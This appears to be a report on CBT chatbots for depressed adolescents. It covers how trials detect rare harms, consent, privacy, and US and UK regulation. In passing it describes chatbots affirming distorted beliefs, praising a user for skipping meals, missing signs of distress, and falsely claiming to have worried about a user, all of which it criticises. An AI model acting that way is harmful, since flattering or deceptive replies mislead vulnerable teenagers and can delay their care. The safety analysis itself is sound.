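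Even a careful study that finds no harm can rule out only fairly high rates. If the true rate of some harm is p, the probability that none of n participants experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers usually look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a rate close to 3 / n. A study of 100 participants with no events can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

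| Participants, none of them harmed | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 3% rate of suicide attempts would be terrible. Among 1,000 pupils given the chatbot by a school, up to 30 could attempt suicide, even if the trial with 100 participants had recorded no attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed every event. If 28 of the 100 participants leave and nobody contacts them, the study covers only 72 people, and the limit rises to about 4%. If the researchers would notice only half of the events among those 72, the limit rises to about 8%. None of these five studies had a method for finding harm, so nobody can calculate a limit for them.

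Harms that also occur without a chatbot are harder to study, because researchers have to show that these harms are more common among chatbot users. Suppose 3% of untreated depressed teenagers harm themselves during a trial and a chatbot doubles this to 6%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 750 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The larger of the two published trials of a CBT chatbot with under-18s had 141 patients in total.

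### What adequate recording would require

Researchers need to define harm before a trial starts. Serious adverse events usually include deaths, threats to life and hospital admissions, but a chatbot can harm people who never go to hospital. A trial could also count any rise of 5 points or more on the PHQ-9, new suicidal thoughts, self-harm, distress at losing access to the chatbot, and decisions to put off getting help. The Kai trial seems not to have counted worsening questionnaire scores as harm.

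Researchers should count harmful replies separately from any harm that follows. A chatbot that praises a user for skipping meals has failed even if she ignores it. The record of staff interventions in the Therabot trial is therefore useful even if nobody came to harm.

Researchers also have to ask participants about harm, because many teenagers will not volunteer that they have hurt themselves. They cannot rely on the chatbot's own crisis detection, since the events it misses are among those they most need to find. A trained person could ask every participant the same questions at fixed times, including a direct question about suicidal thoughts, with a clinician available to respond. The control group needs the same questions on the same schedule, because if only the chatbot's users are asked, the chatbot will seem to cause problems that were equally common in both groups.

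Researchers should pay particular attention to people who leave the study, because some leave when they get worse. When a teenager stops replying, researchers could phone her or her parents, or check clinic records if the family agreed at the start. A ten-minute call would be enough to find out whether she is safe and why she stopped. Researchers should keep questioning participants for some months after treatment, since a chatbot could delay a teenager's decision to seek help without any visible effect in the first four weeks.

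Finally, people with no stake in the product should judge the events. A small panel of clinicians could read the logs and interview notes and decide how serious each event was and whether the chatbot probably contributed. The panel can rate seriousness without knowing who used the chatbot, so that its opinion of chatbots doesn't affect the rating, but it needs to know this to judge whether the chatbot contributed. The panel also needs the power to stop the trial. In the hospital trial of Woebot for Adolescents, the team that published the verdict on adverse events included the maker's staff.

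Even excellent trials will miss rare harms, because ruling out a harm that affects one in 10,000 users requires following about 30,000 users closely. Makers would have to keep recording harms after release by accepting reports from users, parents and clinicians, letting outside reviewers read the relevant logs, and publishing the number of serious events along with the number of users.

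## Replacing or assisting a therapist: ethics and rules

How much evidence a CBT chatbot needs depends on its role. It might replace a therapist for a depressed teenager's whole treatment, support her during the months before she sees a therapist, or help her practise between sessions. It might also direct her to human help that she would not have looked for herself. People who argue about these chatbots often have different roles in mind, and an argument that holds for one role may not hold for another.

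Suppose a 15-year-old fills in a thought record on Monday night, and the chatbot agrees with a belief it should have questioned. If she shows the record to her therapist on Thursday, the therapist can correct the mistake after three days. If she is on a waiting list, the mistake may last until her first appointment, and if the chatbot is her only treatment, it may never be found.

| Role | Who could notice that she is getting worse | Closest evidence |
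|---|---|---|
| Replacing a therapist | Staff employed by the maker, if there are any | Woebot did about as well as four group sessions, with no untreated group |
| Filling a waiting period | The clinic, if it checks on people who are waiting | The London trial of Wysa with adults, which lost too many patients to settle the question |
| Working between sessions | Her therapist | Tulbure's 17 university students, with no control group |
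| Leading her to human help | The person or service she reaches | Trials of single-session online exercises |

Clinics could most easily supervise a chatbot that patients use while waiting for therapy or between sessions, but researchers have hardly studied either use with adolescents. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* cites two earlier reviews that found minimal research on chatbots for mental illness, particularly among young people.

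### When the alternative is no treatment

The best argument for automated support is that it could reach the many teenagers who get no help at all. Human services expand slowly. Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026) reports that only around half of adults with common mental health problems are getting treatment, mostly medication, although the NHS has been expanding talking therapy for two decades. A program with a small effect that reached a million teenagers could do more good than an excellent therapy that reached ten thousand.

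Some teenagers could not see a therapist even if one were available. In November 2025, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed therapy chatbots. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that they saw a possible benefit for children who face stigma or whose parents resist treatment. For example, a boy whose father thinks therapy is for weak people may have no other way to learn a CBT exercise.

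This argument holds only if the chatbot is better than nothing for teenagers, which published trials have not established. Many adolescents already ask general-purpose chatbots for advice when upset, so the realistic alternative to a CBT chatbot is often ChatGPT rather than no support. No published trial appears to have compared CBT chatbots with ChatGPT in this age group.

Even with better evidence, the argument that chatbots improve access would only justify offering them to people who would otherwise get no care, not to a teenager who could see a therapist next week.

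### Who loses if software is cheap

Cheap software could also take money away from staff. Suppose an area has 1,000 depressed teenagers and enough therapists for 400. Therapy improves depression scores by 3 points on average, and a chatbot improves them by 1. Giving the chatbot to the other 600 adds 600 points of improvement to the 1,200 from therapy.

Now suppose the health authority sees that everyone is getting some help and cuts the number of therapist places from 400 to 200. The 200 teenagers who lose their places each do 2 points worse, which lowers the total by 400 points to 1,400. That is still higher than before the chatbot was introduced, so an authority that looked only at the total would call the change a success, even though those 200 teenagers now get worse treatment than they would have had. The total would fall below its original level only if more than 300 of the 400 lost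 their therapist.

There is little evidence yet on whether chatbots have led services to cut staff, but some payers already expect software to lower costs. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, is testing a payment scheme called ACCESS that rewards providers for results. Ross Harper, chief executive of Limbic, one of the companies taking part, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that using new technology to cut costs is "almost baked into" the scheme's payment rates. A clinic might not be able to afford hour-long sessions with a person at those rates.

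Cheap support could help poorer patients most, but they also have the most to lose if it becomes the only kind on offer. Limbic is waiving patients' fees, and its new service works on a landline, so it can reach people without a smartphone or reliable internet. But families who can't pay for a therapist may have to carry on with a chatbot that doesn't help. In the English school survey, pupils who often lacked enough food were already more likely than others to use AI for support.

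A chatbot mainly risks displacing human care when it is used instead of a therapist, but one offered during a wait can also end up as a replacement. A clinic might count a boy as "in treatment" once he has downloaded the app and take him off its waiting list. It could prevent this by keeping his place in the queue and publishing how long patients wait to see a person. Using a chatbot between sessions is less of a threat because it still requires a therapist, though a clinic might be tempted to space the sessions further apart.

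*AI in Child and Adolescent Mental Health*, from the international child psychiatry association IACAPAP, raises a different objection to replacing therapists. It argues that the therapeutic relationship does more than deliver an intervention, and warns that leading AI systems reward engagement even when this compromises safety. Some of its evidence, including a 14-year-old's death, concerns companion chatbots and has little bearing on CBT programs. The point about relationships does apply to CBT, especially for a girl whose main difficulty is that she trusts nobody, but it is no reason to deny her a chatbot that helps with CBT homework between sessions.

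*Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, also reports that 28% of therapists have had clients who received unhelpful therapy guidance from AI. This figure cannot show how often the guidance is bad, because therapists rarely meet people whom a chatbot helped enough that they never sought therapy. Debbie Keenan, who works at a secondary school, adds that AI cannot tell whether a child is distressed or in danger. That is too sweeping, since chatbots now recognise most explicit statements, but they do miss many hints.

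### Consent and assent

Consent is permission from someone with the legal right to give it. Assent is the child's own agreement, which clinicians seek even when a parent has consented. In the United States, a parent must usually consent to a minor's treatment, though many states let older adolescents consent to some counselling themselves. In England, 16- and 17-year-olds can generally consent, and younger children can too if a clinician judges that they understand the treatment well enough.

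An app that anyone can download has no clinician to judge whether a young user can weigh up the risks of treatment by software. Many apps set a minimum age of 13, but that limit comes from laws on collecting children's data online and doesn't show that a 13-year-old can weigh up those risks. A user that age will probably accept the terms without reading them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* sets a stricter standard for therapists who use AI to record or transcribe sessions. The therapist must explain in writing what the AI is for and get the patient's specific agreement, which the patient can later withdraw. Accepting general terms of use does not count. A company offering a CBT chatbot could meet a similar standard by explaining on one short screen whether a person will read a young user's messages, when someone would phone their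 parents and what the company keeps. A user who can't explain these points in their own words hasn't given meaningful assent.

Requiring a parent's consent is reasonable when a chatbot delivers a full course of treatment. It makes less sense when the chatbot only directs teenagers to help, because the requirement would exclude those who are afraid to tell their parents. When a teenager uses a chatbot between therapy sessions, the therapist can include it in the consent the family has already given.

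### Parents, abuse and the duty to act

A therapist who sees a teenager usually explains at the start what will stay private. The therapist will keep an argument with her mother private, for example, but will tell someone else if she plans to kill herself. The teenager can then decide what to say, knowing the consequences.

Chatbots seldom make the limits so clear. ChatGPT's teen accounts can notify parents when the system detects a safety concern. In their debate article, Schleider and Morris say this may help, but only if the alerts match the actual risk and the company is open with young users about them. They warn that alerts could otherwise reduce trust and discourage teenagers from confiding again. False alarms make this worse, and they can make up most of a detector's alerts when crises are rare. Automatic messages to parents would then alarm many families needlessly and reveal what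 their children had written in private.

Abuse needs a different response from suicide risk. If a girl writes that her stepfather hits her, an automatic alert to her household could put her in more danger. Therapists in every US state must report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The reporting laws name people and professions, and it is unclear how they apply to a company whose software receives a disclosure that no employee reads. A chatbot for minors therefore needs a way to reach a trained person outside the home who decides whether contacting a parent is safe.

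Many chatbots leave users at risk to seek help themselves. Zuromski and colleagues object that giving a suicidal teenager a phone number shifts responsibility from the chatbot to her. Who should take that responsibility depends on the chatbot's role. If she uses it between therapy sessions, her therapist is responsible, and needs to receive the chatbot's warning and to have agreed beforehand how quickly to respond. If she uses it while waiting for treatment, responsibility should lie with the clinic that put her on the waiting list and recommended the app. If the chatbot replaces a therapist, only its maker can take responsibility, so the maker needs clinicians on call. If the chatbot refers her to another service, responsibility should pass to that service only once someone there has answered, because otherwise no one would be responsible for a teenager who never opens the link.

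### What happens to the conversations

Illinois law makes a therapist's records and conversations with clients confidential. A consumer chatbot may hold more intimate material than a therapist's notes, including every message word for word. But HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally does not cover an app that people download for themselves.

Utah has filled part of this gap. According to Mondaq's *New Utah AI Laws Change Disclosure Requirements and Identity Protections*, the state bars makers of mental health chatbots from using what people type to target advertisements. It also bars them from selling or sharing identifiable health information or users' messages, with exceptions that include the user's consent. Because of the consent exception, the rule does little to protect a 14-year-old who agrees to everything just to start using the chatbot.

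Users also have to trust whoever controls the data when a product closes. When Woebot announced its closure, it gave users until 30 June 2025 to download their conversations and promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That closure was fairly orderly, but a bankrupt company might see its users' conversations as an asset to sell.

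### Does simulated empathy deceive?

A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" feels no sorrow. If the user knows this, the message is much like the one printed in a sympathy card, which few people would call a lie. Young people often seem to understand the difference between expressing sympathy and feeling it. In *Skepticism and excitement when co-designing just-in-time mental health apps with minoritized youth*, participants thought automated support could be caring but also inauthentic. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 32 young Australians and identified "humanising AI without dehumanising care" as one theme.

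A chatbot that says "I was worried about you last night" is reporting something that did not happen. "I'll always be here for you" is a promise that the company can break by closing the app. A teenager who believes either statement may feel that something is watching over her and not tell a friend how bad things are. A developer could rule out such claims and still allow warm replies, and with a scripted program could be certain that none appear.

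Many American rules require a chatbot to keep reminding users that it is not human. Schleider and Morris see no clear evidence that harmful use comes from mistaking chatbots for people, or that the reminders make conversations safer. The reminders are still worth having because someone might be confused, but they do little for a user who knows she is talking to a chatbot and prefers it to her friends.

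*Tool or Companion?* argues for presenting chatbots as limited tools for tasks such as journaling and tracking symptoms, which can support people until they get accountable help. This approach would suit people who are waiting for treatment or are between sessions. It fits less well with replacing a therapist, because a user who talks to one program about her problems for months is likely to become attached to it, even if the company calls it a tool.

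### A therapist's duties and a company's

| Situation | Licensed therapist | Company with a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Must qualify for a licence and can lose it | Usually decides for itself when the product is ready |
| A client in danger | Must assess the danger and act on it | Often gives contact details |
| Suspected child abuse | Must report it | Legal duty unclear |
| Private information | Confidential by law, with set exceptions | Depends on the terms of use and on patchy state laws |
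| Ending the work | Expected to plan the ending or refer the client on | Can close the app after giving notice |

A licence doesn't guarantee good CBT, and some therapists miss warning signs or break confidences. But a patient can complain to a board that can stop a therapist practising. Zuromski and colleagues point out that chatbot companies can develop a product and then the tests used to judge it.

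Companies can choose to take on more of a therapist's duties. In Limbic's new telephone service, Unpacked, an AI voice agent delivers 20-minute CBT sessions, but a clinician remains responsible for each patient. Clinicians review patients' progress and the content of sessions, get safety alerts as they happen and can take over. Limbic set up its own medical group to provide this oversight, which makes the service more expensive than software alone.

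### Chatbots as bridges

Schleider and Morris want general-purpose chatbots to direct users to help that researchers have tested, rather than refuse to respond or offer open-ended pseudo-therapy. If a teenager told the chatbot that she felt hopeless, it would offer her a single-session intervention, a short exercise designed to help even if she never comes back. She would do the exercise outside the chat, so its content would be the same whichever model she used.

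In a randomised trial run with an online platform, people in crisis received either the standard list of crisis lines or that list plus a single-session exercise. Those who got the exercise felt less hopeless afterwards and were more than twice as likely to use the resources. In a large trial of adolescents with symptoms of depression, two online single-session programs reduced symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive control program. In a study of 12 such programs with American adults, benefits were common immediately afterwards, but only two were still reducing depression after four weeks.

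The adolescent trial is unusually good evidence for this field because it had an active control and a three-month follow-up. It tested the exercises but didn't test whether a teenager would leave a conversation with ChatGPT to do one. Some would ignore the offer of an exercise, as they ignore helpline numbers. A company could easily test this by randomly assigning users to get either the offer or the chatbot's usual reply, then measuring how many finished the exercise and how they felt a week later.

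The proposal also depends on further care being available. A teenager who finishes the exercise and wants a therapist may face the same waiting list as everyone else. Schleider and Morris's plan partly avoids this problem because the exercise is itself a form of help. That makes the plan more realistic than a simple referral, though a ten-minute exercise is not adequate treatment for severe depression.

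Both authors have interests in the outcome. Morris is chief executive of Koko, which has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI to support their users' mental health. Schleider is an unpaid adviser to Koko, co-founded another company, Navi, and helped run several of the studies they cite. Child psychiatrists who distrust products built around engagement might also ask why a company would interrupt a conversation its user is enjoying. It may do so only if a regulator requires it or it fears being sued.

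### State laws in America

One of the researchers behind the American surveys argues in RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) that the results show the problem is not speculative, and calls for rules. Zuromski and colleagues agree that chatbots need regulation but warn that lawmakers are largely acting before there is evidence on what a safe conversation looks like. The rules that states have adopted differ widely.

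| State | Main rule | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | Public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy |
| Nevada | No AI system built to do a mental health professional's work, and no AI doing school counsellors' mental health work | General-purpose chatbots that nobody presents as able to give care |
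| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and limit their use of data | Chatbots that no reasonable person would expect to provide therapy |
| California | Companion chatbots need disclosures and safety protocols, and AI may not imply that it holds a health licence | Tools that do not foster an ongoing relationship |

The Illinois law took effect in August 2025, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to the state's announcement, quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the law aims to protect patients and vulnerable children from unqualified products and to protect the jobs of mental health workers. It bars companies from advertising an AI therapist. It also bars licensed therapists from making a chatbot that offers guidance or emotional support part of a patient's treatment, because that would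 be "therapeutic communication" by AI. The same patient can still use ChatGPT at home, so the law restricts unsupervised use much less than use in which a professional could catch the chatbot's mistakes.

Another clause bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Lawmakers may have been thinking of facial analysis, but a program that flags suicidal messages arguably detects a mental state too. A clinic could therefore read the clause as a ban on the crisis detection its patients need.

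Nevada's law limiting AI in mental healthcare has applied since July 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). It bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a person provided it, according to the text quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*. This describes a CBT chatbot much better than it describes ChatGPT, so a company that hires clinicians and builds in the steps of CBT is more likely to break the law than one that does neither.

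Nevada bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists or social workers (Adams, 2025, *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?*). Schools may use it for appointments and records. A school that wanted a program like Alongside would need legal advice on whether the program does a counsellor's work or only teaches coping skills.

Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could prematurely deny people a safe and effective treatment. This is a serious objection for adults with mild symptoms, given the trials of Kai and Therabot. Nobody has shown that a generative CBT chatbot is safe and effective for adolescents, so a temporary restriction is easier to defend in their case. It would be easier still to defend if the law allowed supervised trials and specified the evidence needed to lift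 the ban.

Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, so an inconspicuous disclaimer does not by itself exempt a company. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days and whenever a user asks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A company can defend itself by showing that it had a detailed safety policy, involved licensed professionals and tested the product regularly. The company must also have filed the policy with the state, according to National Law Review.

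California's Senate Bill 243 focuses on companion chatbots. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* objects that the law emphasises disclosures and internal documents, although a distressed teenager's safety depends on what the chatbot does. The same objection applies to Utah's defence, because a company could have an excellent policy while its chatbot misses every hint of distress. Regulators could reduce this risk by having outsiders test the chatbot with long conversations and publish the results.

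A separate California law bars AI from using terms that imply it has a health care licence. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, notes that the relevant licensing board can act on violations. The law would apply to a character that calls itself a psychologist, but not to a chatbot that gives the same advice without using such a title.

The GUARD Act, introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, proposed banning companion chatbots for minors and requiring companies to check users' ages. The ban would affect CBT chatbots only if they fell under its definition of a companion, which they might well do because many have a name, a personality and a memory.

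### What the FDA regulates

Whether the FDA treats software as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. A program intended to treat depression is a device, while one that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without reference to any illness, is not. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) also describes a middle category of low-risk devices for which the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements. One example is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" when they feel more anxious.

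Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed. By November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none for mental health, and fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, the FDA's list of 1,614 AI devices still included no generative product for a mental health condition.

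At the November 2025 meeting, the advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression. They wanted independent investigators to run the trials and thought waiting lists might not be ideal control groups. Many of the trials that led to the current enthusiasm would not meet that standard. The advisers were more comfortable with a chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reports that they were hesitant about letting children and adolescents use one without a clinician's oversight.

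For young patients, the FDA's advisers asked for large, well-controlled trials and a version designed for each age group. In its question to them, the FDA defined children and adolescents as people aged 21 and under, so many of the university students in chatbot trials count as paediatric patients.

The meeting led to no binding rules. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). The FDA says the paper is not draft or final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds.

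The FDA's TEMPO pilot can let companies offer a device without prior authorisation while they collect data on how well it works. MedTech Dive reports that two of the first four companies chosen work in mental health: Limbic, with Unpacked, and SonderMind, with an app for adults to use alongside therapy or medication. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, devices in the pilot must be for clinician-supervised treatment, and patients must give extra consent. These conditions are sensible, but the patients are on Medicare, so the pilot will produce almost no information about adolescents.

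### Britain and professional advice

British law also regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat illness, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the rules. Limbic has a Class IIa (medium-risk) certificate, and Fierce Healthcare reports that it was the first mental health AI product to get one. Ash left the British market instead. *Therapy Chatbot Ash Withdrawn from U.K. Market as Regulatory Scrutiny Intensifies* (2026), an anonymous blog post, presents the withdrawal as a clash between fast product development and slow medical regulation. A general-purpose chatbot that makes no medical claim can stay on sale without a certificate.

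In 2023, NICE, which advises the NHS in England on treatments, recommended several guided self-help digital CBT programs for children and young people with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood, for use while researchers gathered more evidence. These programs include support from a trained person, so the recommendation does not cover a chatbot used alone.

British ministers have concentrated on social media, which they plan to block for under-16s by the start of 2027. The Nuffield Foundation's *Friend or foe?* presents chatbots as the next problem. A similar block on chatbots would be harder to design because teenagers use the same chatbot for homework and for advice about a panic attack.

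In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on generative chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional. Unlike most of the laws, the advisory covers both general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps, but companies do not have to follow it. It is also of limited use to a teenager who has no professional to turn to.

### Why Woebot closed

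Woebot Health closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). These requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. Language models then created another problem, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on them.

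The FDA does not appear to have ordered the app off the market. Woebot had been available since 2017 as a nonprescription product, and Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the agency had not evaluated, cleared or approved the versions for adults or adolescents. But the company wanted more than a wellness app, and in 2021 its program for postpartum depression received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which can speed up a review but does not authorise a product. Authorisation would have let the company market a treatment, and would probably have made it easier to get insurers to pay. This makes Darcy's account believable, but it comes from the company itself, and a more profitable app might have stayed available under the same rules.

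A company that claims to treat depression has to pay for trials and a review, and may wait years before it can sell anything. These requirements don't apply to a company offering a general-purpose chatbot, even if millions of people tell the chatbot about their depression, and the company earns money from people who use it for other things. Participants in *Managing vulnerability* called the "wellness" label a loophole that lets developers avoid device rules and liability, though general-purpose chatbots don't need the label to do so.

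Under FDA rules, a product's design and distribution can be evidence of its intended use, as well as what the company writes on the label. A general-purpose chatbot with a therapist mode might therefore count as a device. But according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the November 2025 meeting that the committee would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which include the chatbots that most teenagers use.

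Safety concerns, as well as regulation, can lead makers to withdraw purpose-built products. Joe Braidwood closed his therapy chatbot, Yara, in 2025 because he had decided it was too dangerous for people with serious problems (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He said that when someone in crisis reaches out, AI becomes "not just inadequate" but dangerous (Behavioral Health Business, 2025, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*). His decision was responsible, but it can't protect users who move to a chatbot whose maker is less worried about these risks.

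Exempting CBT chatbots from review would keep more of them on sale, including bad ones. It would be better to lower the cost of proof for low-risk programs, for example by publicly funding independent trials. Any chatbot that many teenagers use for support should also have to pass outside safety tests, whatever its maker claims it is for. For now, companies have an incentive to avoid FDA review. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product, and Aguilar reports that they will avoid the agency this time.
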